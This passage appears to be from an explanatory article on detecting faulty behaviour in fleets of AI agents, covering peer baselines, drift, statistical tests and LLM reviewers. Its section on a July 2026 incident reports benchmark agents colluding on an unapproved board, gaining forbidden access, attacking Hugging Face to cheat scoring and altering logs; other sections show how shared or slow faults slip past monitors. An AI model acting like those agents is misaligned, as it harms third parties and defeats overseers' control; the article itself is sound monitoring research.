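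The comparison with other models is more informative. The four models Begin and colleagues tested answered the same questions, so any difficulty common to all four also contributes to the correlation of 0.396 between them. The correlation between copies of the same model is 0.283 higher, a rough measure of what copies share beyond what different models share. Begin and colleagues concede that a test full of popular misconceptions may inflate the correlations.

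Questions without right answers are another way around the objection. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to name any city, colour, flower and so on, across twelve topics. Two copies of one model gave the same answer 58% of the time, compared with 37% for two different models and 14% for two people in the same group. No answer is harder than another here, although some come to mind more easily. The human figure also depends on the choice of baseline, in this case English-speaking participants in the United States. Still, the order of the three figures is hard to attribute to difficulty, and it supports the idea that copies of a model share more than different models do.

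When the retailer chooses a null model, it decides which shared behaviour to treat as normal. If all fifty agents read an extra record for hospital customers, an analyst who includes customer type in the expected count will find nothing unusual. That result is correct if hospital refunds require the extra record, but wrong if the agents open it only because of a quirk in the model they share.

### What makes copies of a model differ

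Agents running on the same model still differ in their prompts, tools, memories and random choices. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses words. In tests by Begin and colleagues, raising Llama's temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the error correlation from 0.845 to 0.536 with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.213, but accuracy dropped from about 70% to 61.9%. Giving ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy.

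Behavior also varies more when instructions are unclear. In Yagubyan's tests, the similarity of arguments averaged 0.72 on well-specified tasks but 0.52 on vague ones, such as helping someone prepare for tomorrow's meetings. But when Ballestero and colleagues told models that they would earn a reward only if their answer differed from another model's, copies of the same model still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

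More variation between agents can raise the effective number of peers, N_eff, while making individual faults harder to detect and common faults no easier. Suppose the retailer raises the temperature and the individual standard deviation doubles from 1 to 2. The correlation between agents falls from 0.9 to 0.69, and N_eff rises from 1.1 to 1.4. But the shared variance is still 9, and the fleet's average is a slightly worse estimate of m. The agent that reads 4 extra records now scores 1.98 instead of 3.96, and a fault in every agent still scores 0.

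Variation among the agents helps only if it changes whether an agent shows the fault. Suppose half the agents have a prompt that tells them to open only the buyer's record, and this stops the model's habit of opening an extra one. The fault then affects 25 agents instead of 50, and the two halves differ by one record per request. Different tools can have the same effect, such as a search that returns one record at a time for some of the agents. Separate memories help if the fault comes from something an agent has stored, but not if it comes from training. The retailer also has to compare agents across these differences instead of grouping them by prompt.

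Rerunning a session can also help locate the cause. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study a related problem in training classifiers. Retraining on the same data with a new random seed won't help much if an error comes from a gap in the data, but if the error comes from the seed, several retrained versions are unlikely to all make it. Their proofs concern training rather than running agents, but the reasoning carries over. The retailer could replay a request twenty times in a test environment where no refund is paid. If the agent reads sixty records in one replay and three in the others, chance in the model's sampling played a large part. If it reads sixty in all twenty, the cause lies in something the replays share, which could be the model, the prompt, the search tool or the request itself.

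## When the fleet's own behaviour sets the baseline

A habit can also spread through a fleet gradually. Suppose the retailer's refund agents share a store of notes, and one agent writes that it is safer to open an extra customer record before paying a refund. Each day more agents read the note and start opening one extra record per request. Because the retailer compares each agent with its peers, the baseline changes as the habit spreads.

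### How the mean and the median move

Let f be the share of agents with the habit and D the number of extra records, here 10. The previous section's calculation for faulty agents implies that, in a large fleet, an agent with the habit lies (1 − f)D above the mean and an agent without it lies fD below.

By contrast, the median (the middle value when the agents are sorted by their counts) hardly moves while fewer than half the agents have the habit, because the middle agent is still one without it. The distance from the median therefore stays close to D. Once more than half have the habit, the middle agent has it too, and the distance falls towards zero. The table gives both distances for a large fleet in which the other differences between agents have a standard deviation of 1.

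| Share with the habit | With the habit, from the mean | With the habit, from the median | Without it, from the mean | Without it, from the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 9.9 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 9.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |
| 40% | 6.0 | 9.0 | −4.0 | −1.0 |
| 49% | 5.1 | 7.9 | −4.9 | −2.1 |
| 51% | 4.9 | 2.1 | −5.1 | −7.9 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 1.0 | −6.0 | −9.0 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 0.1 | −9.0 | −9.9 |

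Once 60% of the agents read the wrong number of records, those that still read the right number are the outliers. In other cases, the outlier is the agent at fault. When the retailer told its agents to stop opening customers' phone numbers, the one that carried on was correctly identified as the outlier. Neither the mean nor the median shows whether the majority's behaviour has changed for better or worse.

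The mean does worse than the table suggests if the retailer also estimates the spread from the same fleet. With s as the standard deviation of the other differences, the variance of all the counts is s² + f(1 − f)D², so the typical agent with the habit scores

z = (1 − f)D / √(s² + f(1 − f)D²).

This gives a z of 2.8 when 10% of the agents have the habit, 1.7 at 25% and 1.2 at 40%. As D grows, z approaches √((1 − f)/f) but never exceeds it. At 10% the limit is 3, so a detector that alerts above 3 standard deviations would miss the typical agent with the habit even if the habit added thousands of records.

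A score based on the median also needs a measure of spread, usually the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the agents' distances from their median. Multiplied by 1.48, it equals the standard deviation for normally distributed data. The same agents then score 8.6, 6.1 and 3.1. An operator who expects several agents to share a fault should therefore prefer the median, though it also fails once half the agents have the fault.

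The fleet's spread gives a separate, temporary warning. The standard deviation rises from 1 to 5.1 by the time half the agents have the habit, then falls back to 1 as the rest adopt it. A retailer that plots the standard deviation every day could see the habit arriving, but one that first checks after every agent has the habit would find a normal spread.

### Baselines that follow the fleet

A comparison with last month's agents would reveal the habit, as long as the baseline stays where it was last month. Many operators update their baselines continually, because customers, tools and policies change. One common method moves the baseline part of the way towards each new day's value. If b is the baseline, x the day's value and a the share that the baseline takes in, then

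new baseline = (1 − a)b + ax.

Suppose the fleet's behaviour drifts by d a day. The gap between behaviour and baseline, g = x − b, becomes (1 − a)g + d the next day, because the baseline closes a share a of the gap while the drift adds d. The gap stops growing when these two effects balance, which happens at

g = d/a.

For example, the retailer's agents initially read 300 customer records per 100 requests. Each day, the baseline moves 1/30 of the way toward that day's figure, and an alarm sounds if the figure is 30 records above the baseline. If the agents read 0.9 more records each day, the gap between the figure and the baseline levels off near 27. After a year, they read about 629 records per 100 requests, more than twice as many as at the start, without setting off the alarm. The table compares this rolling baseline with one the retailer fixed on the first day.

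| Daily drift | Gap from the rolling baseline settles at | Rolling alarm sounds | Fixed alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | never | day 60 |
| 0.9 | 27 | never | day 34 |
| 1.1 | 33 | day 71 | day 28 |
| 2.0 | 60 | day 21 | day 15 |

A drift of less than one record a day never triggers the rolling alarm, however far it goes. Keeping flagged days out of the baseline doesn't help, because a drift this slow never causes a flag.

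A sudden change does set off the alarm, but only temporarily. If the agents start reading 60 extra records per 100 requests overnight, the gap begins at 60 and shrinks by a thirtieth of its remaining size each day. After about three weeks it drops below 30 and the alarm stops, although the agents still read the extra records. An operator who assumes the problem is solved when the alarm stops would close the case.

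A slower baseline catches slower drifts but takes longer to adjust to legitimate changes. With a = 1/300, the alarm responds to any drift above 0.1 records a day, but if a new returns policy adds 60 records, the alarm sounds for about seven months. Sharif's proposal to use a 24-hour and a 90-day baseline together reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it. A plain average of the previous 90 days trails a steady drift by about 45 days' worth, so with the same alarm level it would still miss drifts below about 0.66 records a day.

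Comparing the agents with one another doesn't fill this gap, because a drift that they all share cancels.

### What a model update does to an old baseline

A new model version can change the whole fleet's behaviour in a day. Suppose an update makes every refund agent read ten more records per ten requests, while the standard deviation among the agents stays at 1. On the first day, ordinary agents score about 10 against the old baseline, so reviewers get alerts about all of them.

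Individual faults are harder to find in the weeks after the update. When half the sessions in the baseline date from after the update, the baseline's mean is 5 records below the agents' new normal count, and its standard deviation is 5.1. An agent that reads 4 records more than its peers then scores (5 + 4)/5.1 ≈ 1.8, compared with 4 before the update. An agent that reads 4 fewer than its peers scores only 0.2, and almost any other count between the old and new normal counts also looks normal.

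The retailer could instead discard the old baseline and build a new one. With 10,000 sessions a week, it would soon have enough ordinary refunds, but it handles only about 40 hospital requests a quarter, so a new baseline for those would take months. It could also keep the old sessions and add 10 to their counts. This restores the comparison between agents at once if the update changed nothing else, but it also treats the 10 extra records as normal, so somebody should first decide whether refunds need them.

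Gradual rollouts bring back the problem with the median. A comparison across the fleet flags the agents running the new version while they are a minority. Once most agents have updated, it flags those still on the old version, though nothing about them has changed.

A series of small updates can also pass unnoticed. If the provider releases a new version every 30 days and each makes the agents read 15 more records per 100 requests, the gap from the rolling baseline peaks at about 24 after each release, below the alarm level of 30. After a year, the agents read about 180 more records per 100 requests than at the start, and no alarm has been raised.

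### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, a large fleet of agents at OpenAI misbehaved in a way that was rare in one comparison group and normal in another. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and the agents were supposed to work in isolation.

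Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked so that they could cheat it.

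The assigned task strongly influenced which agents used the board. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

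The table shows how unusual it was for an agent to join the attack. It assumes 30,000 agents, spread evenly over the tasks, because neither report gives the exact number launched. The second row also assumes that 93% of the attackers had unsolved tasks. The other two rows use published figures.

| Comparison group | Agents | Joined the attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents launched (assumed total) | 30,000 | about 700 | 2.3% |
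| Agents with unsolved tasks (assumed) | about 6,600 | about 650 | 10% |
| Users of the message board | about 1,200 | about 700 | 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | 480 or more | over 90% |

Joining was unusual across the whole fleet, but most agents on the board joined. A detector that grouped agents by their communication patterns would have compared attackers mainly with other attackers, which is the circular grouping described earlier. Even grouping by task, which is usually good practice, would have made joining look about four times as common as it was across the whole fleet.

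The widest comparison also becomes weaker as more agents join the attack. In a conformal test against the assumed 30,000 agents, the first attacker would have had a p-value of about 0.00003. The p-value would have passed 0.01 by the time 300 had joined and reached 0.023 with all 700. A detector with a threshold of 0.01 could have caught the early attackers but would not have flagged a late one.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 20% of agents already on the board were taking part when one agent first succeeded against Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July. Participation in this group climbed to over 90% within a day. At least one agent called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. An agent that stayed out would have been the outlier among board users that afternoon.

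Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about the misconduct. They found between three and six, and none went through with it. A detector that recorded whether each agent raised the alarm would have given every agent the same value and an outlier score of zero.

These calculations are a retrospective illustration, not a test of a deployed detector. They use a label, "joined the attack", that nobody had at the time. Wijk and colleagues assigned it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered some of the attackers, and they caution that their AI analysts made errors. A detector running in July would have had to find a feature in the raw logs that separated the attack from the agents' authorised hacking exercises. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had altered log entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently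 always as small tests, but OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see.

Earlier data would not have provided a clean baseline either, because even a baseline from June would have included agents leaving messages for one another. OpenAI traces the first message of this kind to 12 May, during a training run, and says the internal research model behind most of the attack trained while such a board existed.

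OpenAI also looked back at how often agents misbehaved during one of the training runs that produced this model. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, so a monitor that counted only the total would have missed a sharp rise in its more serious forms, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share.

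### Influence between agents

The calculations in the previous section assumed that agents on one model behave alike without communicating. On the message board, agents also changed other agents' behaviour.

A small model shows the difference. Let yᵢ be how far agent i's behaviour departs from the common mean, and suppose each agent moves towards the fleet's average departure, ȳ, with strength λ:

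yᵢ = c + uᵢ + λȳ.

Here c is the part that comes from the shared model and uᵢ is the agent's own part. Averaging over the fleet gives ȳ = (c + ū)/(1 − λ). If λ = 0.8, influence multiplies the common shift by five, so a shared tendency to read 2 extra records becomes a tendency to read 10. But yᵢ − ȳ is still uᵢ − ū, as it would be without influence, so comparing the agents with each other can't detect the larger shift.

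Influence can also spread one agent's fault to the rest of the fleet. In a fleet of fifty with c = 0, an agent that reads 50 extra records raises the average by 1 if the others ignore it, and by 5 if λ = 0.8.

One harmless convention on the board shows both kinds of similarity. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one for its own reasons. Wijk and colleagues believe that this was an independent invention, as one would expect from copies of a model with the same problem. Later, another agent inspected an existing mailbox and copied the idea. The mailboxes look alike in a log, and a reader can tell which ones were copies only from the order of events and the agents' written reasoning.

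Agents also influenced one another during the attack. After one agent shared a working technique, hundreds of others left what they were doing and joined in. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, an AI classifier found that 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour and 21 mentioned helping their peers. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Occasionally, agents restrained one another. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another objected on ethical grounds and the first dropped the plan.

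The 90% participation rate doesn't measure the board's influence, though. Agents came to the board because they had been trying to get around tasks they couldn't solve, so many may already have been inclined to cheat. Measuring the board's effect would require a comparison with similar agents that never saw it but had the same tasks and the same time to work on them.

Influence also spread between models. About 95% of the attackers ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. A search for transcripts that mentioned the board returned 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from Sol. These figures suggest that roughly 62% of the internal model's board users joined the attack, compared with 29% of Sol's. A mixed fleet may therefore have been somewhat more resistant, but the two groups may also have differed in their tasks or run times.

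### The alerts that OpenAI received

Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal team at OpenAI noticed that an agent was using the message board and that agents had forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this among the signals the company failed to act on. OpenAI also describes three alerts from its monitoring systems.

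| Date | Alert | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool reported scanning of the internal research network. | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and the message board. On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. |
| 5 July | Monitoring systems raised an alert after heavy agent traffic had made a shared software service unavailable. | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access. They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. |
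| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual identity-related calls connected with the same service. | OpenAI began stopping the runs that day and found evidence of a link to Hugging Face on 20 July. |

OpenAI mentions no alert between 5 and 19 July in its account, although the main attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

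On 27 June, the responders had already found the cause and let the run continue, so a more sensitive detector would not have changed the outcome. OpenAI says that the leaders of incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The alerts came from the network and the services the agents used, and judging from OpenAI's descriptions, none depended on comparing agents with their peers. The service that failed on 4 July was carrying the whole fleet's traffic. When every agent sends more requests, the total load on that service rises, but the difference between one agent and the average of the others does not.

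OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight and gives no false-alarm rate.

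## Reference points that the fleet did not produce

Suppose all fifty refund agents open one customer record per request that they don't need. They average 40 records per ten requests when 30 would do. In the notation introduced for the fleet, this average is close to m + c, with m = 30 and c = 10, and the agents' own counts can't separate the two. To find the fault, the retailer has to subtract a reference value, r, that comes from somewhere else:

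(m + c) − r.

The ten extra records show up if r is near 30, but if the cause of the fault also raised r, some or all of the fault cancels out again.

### Earlier versions and other models

A *frozen baseline* is a fixed set of traces from an earlier model version that people have read and approved. If that version read 30 records per ten requests and the new one reads 40, the comparison shows the increase on the day of the update. Unlike a rolling baseline, a frozen one still shows the increase a year later and also reveals slow drift.

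The comparison assumes that the earlier version worked properly, so somebody has to read the traces. If both versions open the extra record, r is 40 and the difference is zero. The reviewers have to check each trace against the returns policy, because checking the traces against one another would bring back the original problem.

A frozen baseline also goes out of date. If a new policy requires agents to check the gift recipient's record, every new session will differ from the approved ones for a good reason, and the retailer will have to approve new traces. Under AEBA, which Sharif proposes, the operator must log and sign every deployment, such as new code or a new model version, and an abrupt shift in behaviour raises an alert if no signed deployment preceded it. This helps to separate unauthorised changes from planned ones, but a planned update can also introduce a fault.

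The retailer can instead give the same requests to agents on a different model, in a test environment where no refund is paid. If the second model reads 31 records per ten requests, the difference of 9 suggests a peculiarity in one of the two models, but it doesn't show which, since the second model may be skipping a record that the policy requires. Testing a few more models would help. If they read 30, 31 and 32 records, a reviewer has good reason to look at the fleet first.

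Comparing the models with one another still doesn't reveal problems they share. They all use the retailer's search tool and returns policy, so a fault in either raises every model's count. The models' own errors also overlap, as Begin and colleagues found. Cohen and colleagues describe one way this can happen. If a group makes up a share p of all cases, a training set of n examples contains none from that group with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a group of one in 10,000 and a set of 10,000 examples, that is 37%. Every model trained on the set may then fail on that group, however accurate it is otherwise. The proof concerns simple classifiers, but it gives reason to doubt that agreement between several models means much for rare cases, such as the retailer's hospital customers.

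### Human records and written limits

Records from when people handled refunds, before the agents did, can reveal a habit that every available model shares. Ballestero and colleagues found that people's choices vary more than models' choices do.

But staff and agent logs have to count actions the same way. If a staff screen shows three customer records at once and the system logs one read, agents that log a read for each record will look wasteful when they are not. It is safer to compare results that don't depend on the software, such as the share of refunds paid or the number of customers whose data was seen. Staff also have bad habits, and an agent that avoids them will look like an outlier. Old records become less relevant every year, and there are none for tasks that only agents have done.

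The retailer can keep the human baseline current by sending a few requests to staff each week. It should choose them at random, because staff who get only the difficult cases will have to read more records. Fifty requests would be enough to detect this fault, which adds one record per request. If the staff's counts have a standard deviation of 1, the average of fifty has a standard error of about 0.14, and the extra record is about seven times that.

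A written limit can be checked without comparing an agent to its peers or its own history. If an agent may open only the records of customers linked to the order, and the unnecessary record belongs to someone else, all fifty agents break the rule on the first day. Software can also enforce the rule before the record opens. Sharif includes a limit that prevents a new agent's permissions from exceeding those of the agent that launched it.

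A limit works only if somebody foresaw the fault and set the limit tightly enough to catch it. For example, a cap of ten records per request would never stop these agents, because they read four.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) compares written checks with a language model that reviews reported scientific results. The checks test whether every number in a report matches its source. They flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their results files or logs, but none of 25 fabricated results that were wrong in the same way throughout. The language model flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason for 21. Dong, an independent researcher, tested his own system with deliberately inserted faults, so the exact counts may not carry over. Still, one would expect this pattern from written checks, which reliably find the inconsistencies they are written to detect but miss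 an error that is consistent across everything they compare.

### Testing whether the fleet has changed

A peer comparison ranks today's agents against one another. *Fleet-level change detection* instead compares the distribution of today's traces with a fixed reference, so it can detect a shift that leaves the ranking unchanged.

One suitable statistic is the *energy distance*. If x and x′ stand for sessions in the reference and y and y′ for today's sessions, it is

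E = 2 · mean|x − y| − mean|x − x′| − mean|y − y′|.

The first term measures how far today's sessions lie from the reference, and the other two subtract the spread within each sample. Some texts call the square root of E the energy distance. For records with several features, the Euclidean distance replaces the absolute difference.

Suppose four reference sessions contain 2, 3, 3 and 4 reads, and four of today's contain 3, 4, 4 and 5. The 16 absolute differences between the two samples add up to 18, so their mean is 1.125. Within each sample, the mean absolute difference over all 16 pairings, including each session with itself, is 0.75. The energy distance is twice the mean between the samples minus the mean within each, or 2.25 − 0.75 − 0.75 = 0.75. The table compares the same reference with other possible results.

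| Today's reads | What happened | Mean | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 3, 4 | Nothing | 3 | 0 |
| 3, 4, 4, 5 | Every session has one more read | 4 | 0.75 |
| 1, 2, 2, 3 | Every session has one fewer read | 2 | 0.75 |
| 1, 3, 3, 5 | The reads are more spread out | 3 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the distance picks up a change that a comparison of averages would miss, because the mean hasn't moved. The two rows above it show the main limitation, that the distance measures only the size of a change. An update that adds an unnecessary read and one that removes an unnecessary read both score 0.75, so somebody has to read traces from before and after the update to find out whether the change is bad.

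An analyst can use a *permutation test* to judge whether an E of 0.75 could be chance. The test mixes the sessions, splits them into two new groups and recalculates E. With eight sessions there are 70 possible splits, and 34 of them give an E of at least 0.75. The p-value is therefore 0.49, so the difference in the example could easily be chance. If the retailer had 400 sessions on each side in the same proportions, E would still be 0.75, but random splits would average about 0.005. With 10,000 sessions a week, almost any difference will be statistically significant, so the retailer should base its alarm on both the size of E and the p-value.

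The energy distance isn't the most sensitive choice for every kind of change. In simulations with samples of 30 and 42 records, *Goodness of Fit Tests Based on Joint Densities of Multiple Sample Statistics* (2026) found that a permutation test built on the mean, variance and two measures of shape did better than the energy distance in every case tried except a difference in means.

Tools have no natural distance between them, so comparing tool choices requires a different measure. *AgentProv* (2026) uses the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which is closely related to the energy distance. In the simple form it uses, the squared discrepancy is the sum of the squared differences between the frequencies of each choice. If agents began 90% of reference sessions with find_order and 10% with read_customer, and the shares are now 70% and 30%, the squared discrepancy is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

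Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a monitor based on the energy distance. It regularly sends a model the same set of prompts, 800 requests in all, turns the short answers into embeddings and compares them with a stored baseline. They tested it by changing the model's family, version, numerical precision, serving software or temperature, with no signal to the monitor that anything had changed. The monitor detected every change at its next check except a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 checks to detect. The tests covered short text answers, not agents' tool calls.

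Fixed prompts avoid a common source of false alarms. If wholesalers send a larger share of this week's requests, the distribution of reads will change even though the agents haven't. The retailer could replay the same 200 requests every night, but the replay would miss any fault that none of them triggers. The retailer can also test live traffic separately for each task.

Testing every day causes false alarms of its own. At a threshold of p ≤ 0.05, the retailer would get about 18 a year even if the fleet never changed. Leshin and colleagues instead accumulate the evidence from successive checks and report a change only when the total is large enough.

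In December 2025 their monitor detected a change at Parasail, a company that hosts models for others. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The distance the monitor measured did not indicate whether customers should worry about the change.

After each detected change, the monitor adopts the latest answers as its new baseline, which makes sense for keeping a log of changes. A retailer looking for faults would also need to keep the approved reference, because otherwise the monitor would treat faulty behaviour as normal as soon as it had reported the change. Leshin and colleagues also compare each company hosting a model with all the others, and divide its distance by the median company's. They note that this score is sensitive to individual outliers but not to uniform shifts, which is also a limitation of comparing the refund agents with each other.

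### Reading sessions at random

An audit's random sample of unflagged sessions can also reveal a fault that the detector scores as normal. A reviewer who recognises the fault needs only one trace if it occurs in every session. If it occurs in 5% of sessions, 59 traces have a 95% chance of including at least one example.

A clean result also sets an upper limit on how common the fault can be. If a share p of sessions contains it, the probability that n random sessions are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

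p ≤ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If none of 3,000 sessions shows the fault, the retailer can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 0.1%. Among 10,000 sessions a week, that still allows up to ten bad ones. Reading 3,000 traces at ten minutes each takes 500 hours. A retailer that set aside ten of its 60 weekly reviews for random sessions would read 520 in a year, and could rule out rates above about 0.6%.

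This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise the fault whenever they see it. Medical researchers face the same difficulty with side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives the 3/n rule, says to ask first how thorough the methods of detection were. If reviewers recognise a share s of the bad sessions they read, the limit becomes

p ≤ 3/(n · s).

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used this kind of calculation to plan reviews of agents' transcripts. To rule out a fault rate of 5%, they needed about 75 clean transcripts with human reviewers, who they assumed would recognise 80% of faults, and about 120 with an automated scanner, which they assumed would recognise 50%. Their scanners also found some faults that human reviewers would have had difficulty finding without help, so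 even a careful person may miss some.

For the retailer, 3,000 clean sessions give an upper limit of 0.13% on the rate of bad sessions if reviewers recognise 80% of them, and 0.2% if they recognise half. If all the reviewers believe that refunds require the extra customer record, s is zero and there is no upper limit, so the fault could be in every trace they approved. The retailer can estimate s by mixing known bad sessions into the sample and counting how many the reviewers catch, but only for faults that somebody has already identified.

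Sampling can also miss a fault concentrated in a small group. The retailer handles about 130,000 sessions a quarter, 40 of them for hospitals. A random sample of 3,000 would include about one hospital session on average and has a 39% chance of including none. Agents could be mishandling every hospital request, and the overall limit would still be correct because 40 sessions are 0.03% of the total. Sampling each type of customer separately fixes this if the retailer knows which types matter.

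### Reviewers that share the agents' blind spots

A language model can read far more traces than people can, and Google's monitoring system uses one to review flagged sessions. But if the reviewing model resembles the one the agents run on, it may make the same mistakes as the agents.

Suppose the agents and the reviewing model would each mishandle a share q of requests, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. If the reviewer approves an agent's mistake whenever it would have made the same one itself, the share of mistakes it approves is

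q + ρ(1 − q).

If q = 20% and errors are independent, the reviewer approves 20% of the agents' mistakes. It approves 52% if errors have the correlation of 0.40 that Begin and colleagues measured between different models, and 74% if they have the 0.68 measured for a single model. Those correlations come from quiz answers, so the percentages are only illustrative, but they show that a reviewer that succeeds 80% of the time on its own can be much worse at checking a similar model's work.

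Kim and colleagues found this effect in multiple-choice questions with known answers. They used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, marking the other models' answers against its own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated more accurate models, because it rejected their correct answers when its own were wrong.

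Reviewers may also favour work in a familiar style. This is hard to measure, since a judge that prefers its own company's answers may be right about their quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the scores that a judge gives its own answers with reference judgments of their quality. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compares different judges on the same candidates. It uses two sizes of model from each of four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), so that no judge assesses its own answers. In 9,312 judgments of paired answers to 194 prompts, judges favoured their own family 6.7 percentage points more than other judges did. The difference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

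Awuni and colleagues also had people judge a subset of the pairs without knowing which models had written the answers. Accounting for these judgments did not reduce the effect. Part of the effect seems to come from familiarity, since text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per word fragment. Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the winner in 55.4% of cases, which is a much larger problem than favouritism for anyone who asks a model which of two traces looks better.

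The bias doesn't appear in every model. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Awuni and colleagues got a different result for Llama, which may be because the studies used different versions or because one scored single answers and the other compared two. An operator therefore has to test the reviewer it plans to use.

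How the operator asks for a review can matter too. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models assess actions either in a new conversation or as a follow-up in the conversation where the action took place. In one test, the AUROC for separating working software patches from faulty ones was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model had written the patch in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. In another setting, the follow-up format made approval of a patch containing a planted vulnerability five times as likely.

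Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference on its own. The bias was also much weaker for patches by other models, so a developer who tests a reviewer on old examples may overestimate how well it will check its own work. Khullar and colleagues used simple tasks and prompts, so the size of the effect in long sessions is unclear. Moving the trace to a new conversation is an easy precaution, but it doesn't help if the model would make the same mistake in both conversations.

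Dong's system requires the reviewer to be a model from a different company than the model it reviews. Dong had Claude Haiku 4.5 write scientific programs, then had both Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra review them eight times. With the clearer of two task descriptions, Terra flagged 72.8% of the faulty programs and Haiku about 26%. But Terra also flagged 36% of the correct programs and Haiku 18%, so part of the difference is that Terra flagged programs more often, whether or not they were faulty. The two models also ran with different sampling settings.

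Dong's tests on general programming show how much the results depend on which objections count. When Dong counted only objections serious enough to block the work, a stronger model from Haiku's own developer caught 26.4 percentage points fewer faults than Terra. When Dong also counted minor objections, the stronger model caught more, 59.1% compared with 34.5%, but it also flagged more correct programs. These results are weak evidence that a model is especially likely to miss mistakes made by models from its own developer.

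Tests on 110 faulty programs are stronger evidence that changing the reviewer isn't enough. Three families of reviewers, with twenty readings between them, missed 57 of the programs. Six families with forty readings still missed 32. Two raters, both language models, judged that in 44 of the 57 cases the written specification left unclear what the program should do. A refund reviewer has the same problem if the returns policy doesn't specify whose records an agent may open. The retailer should therefore give reviewers the written limits along with the trace, and have people read a random sample of the sessions that the reviewing model approved.

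### Which comparison can show which fault

The fault's spread and its starting date largely determine where the retailer should look.

| Fault | Comparison able to show it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| One agent behaves differently | Peers doing the same task | The peers don't have the fault, and the features used to choose them don't depend on it. |
| Many agents share a fault, but fewer than half | The fleet's median, or a frozen baseline | The retailer doesn't group the faulty agents together. |
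| Most agents share a fault | A frozen baseline, or traces from both the majority and the minority | The reviewer doesn't assume that the majority is right. |
| The whole fleet changes on one date | A two-sample test against a frozen baseline, followed by a review of the traces | The earlier behaviour was sound, and the tasks are comparable. |
| The whole fleet has had the fault from the start | Another model, staff records, written limits or a random audit | The chosen standard doesn't contain the fault, and reviewers would recognise it. |
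| The whole fleet drifts slowly | A fixed reference, with an alarm on the total change | Nobody updates the reference to follow the fleet. |
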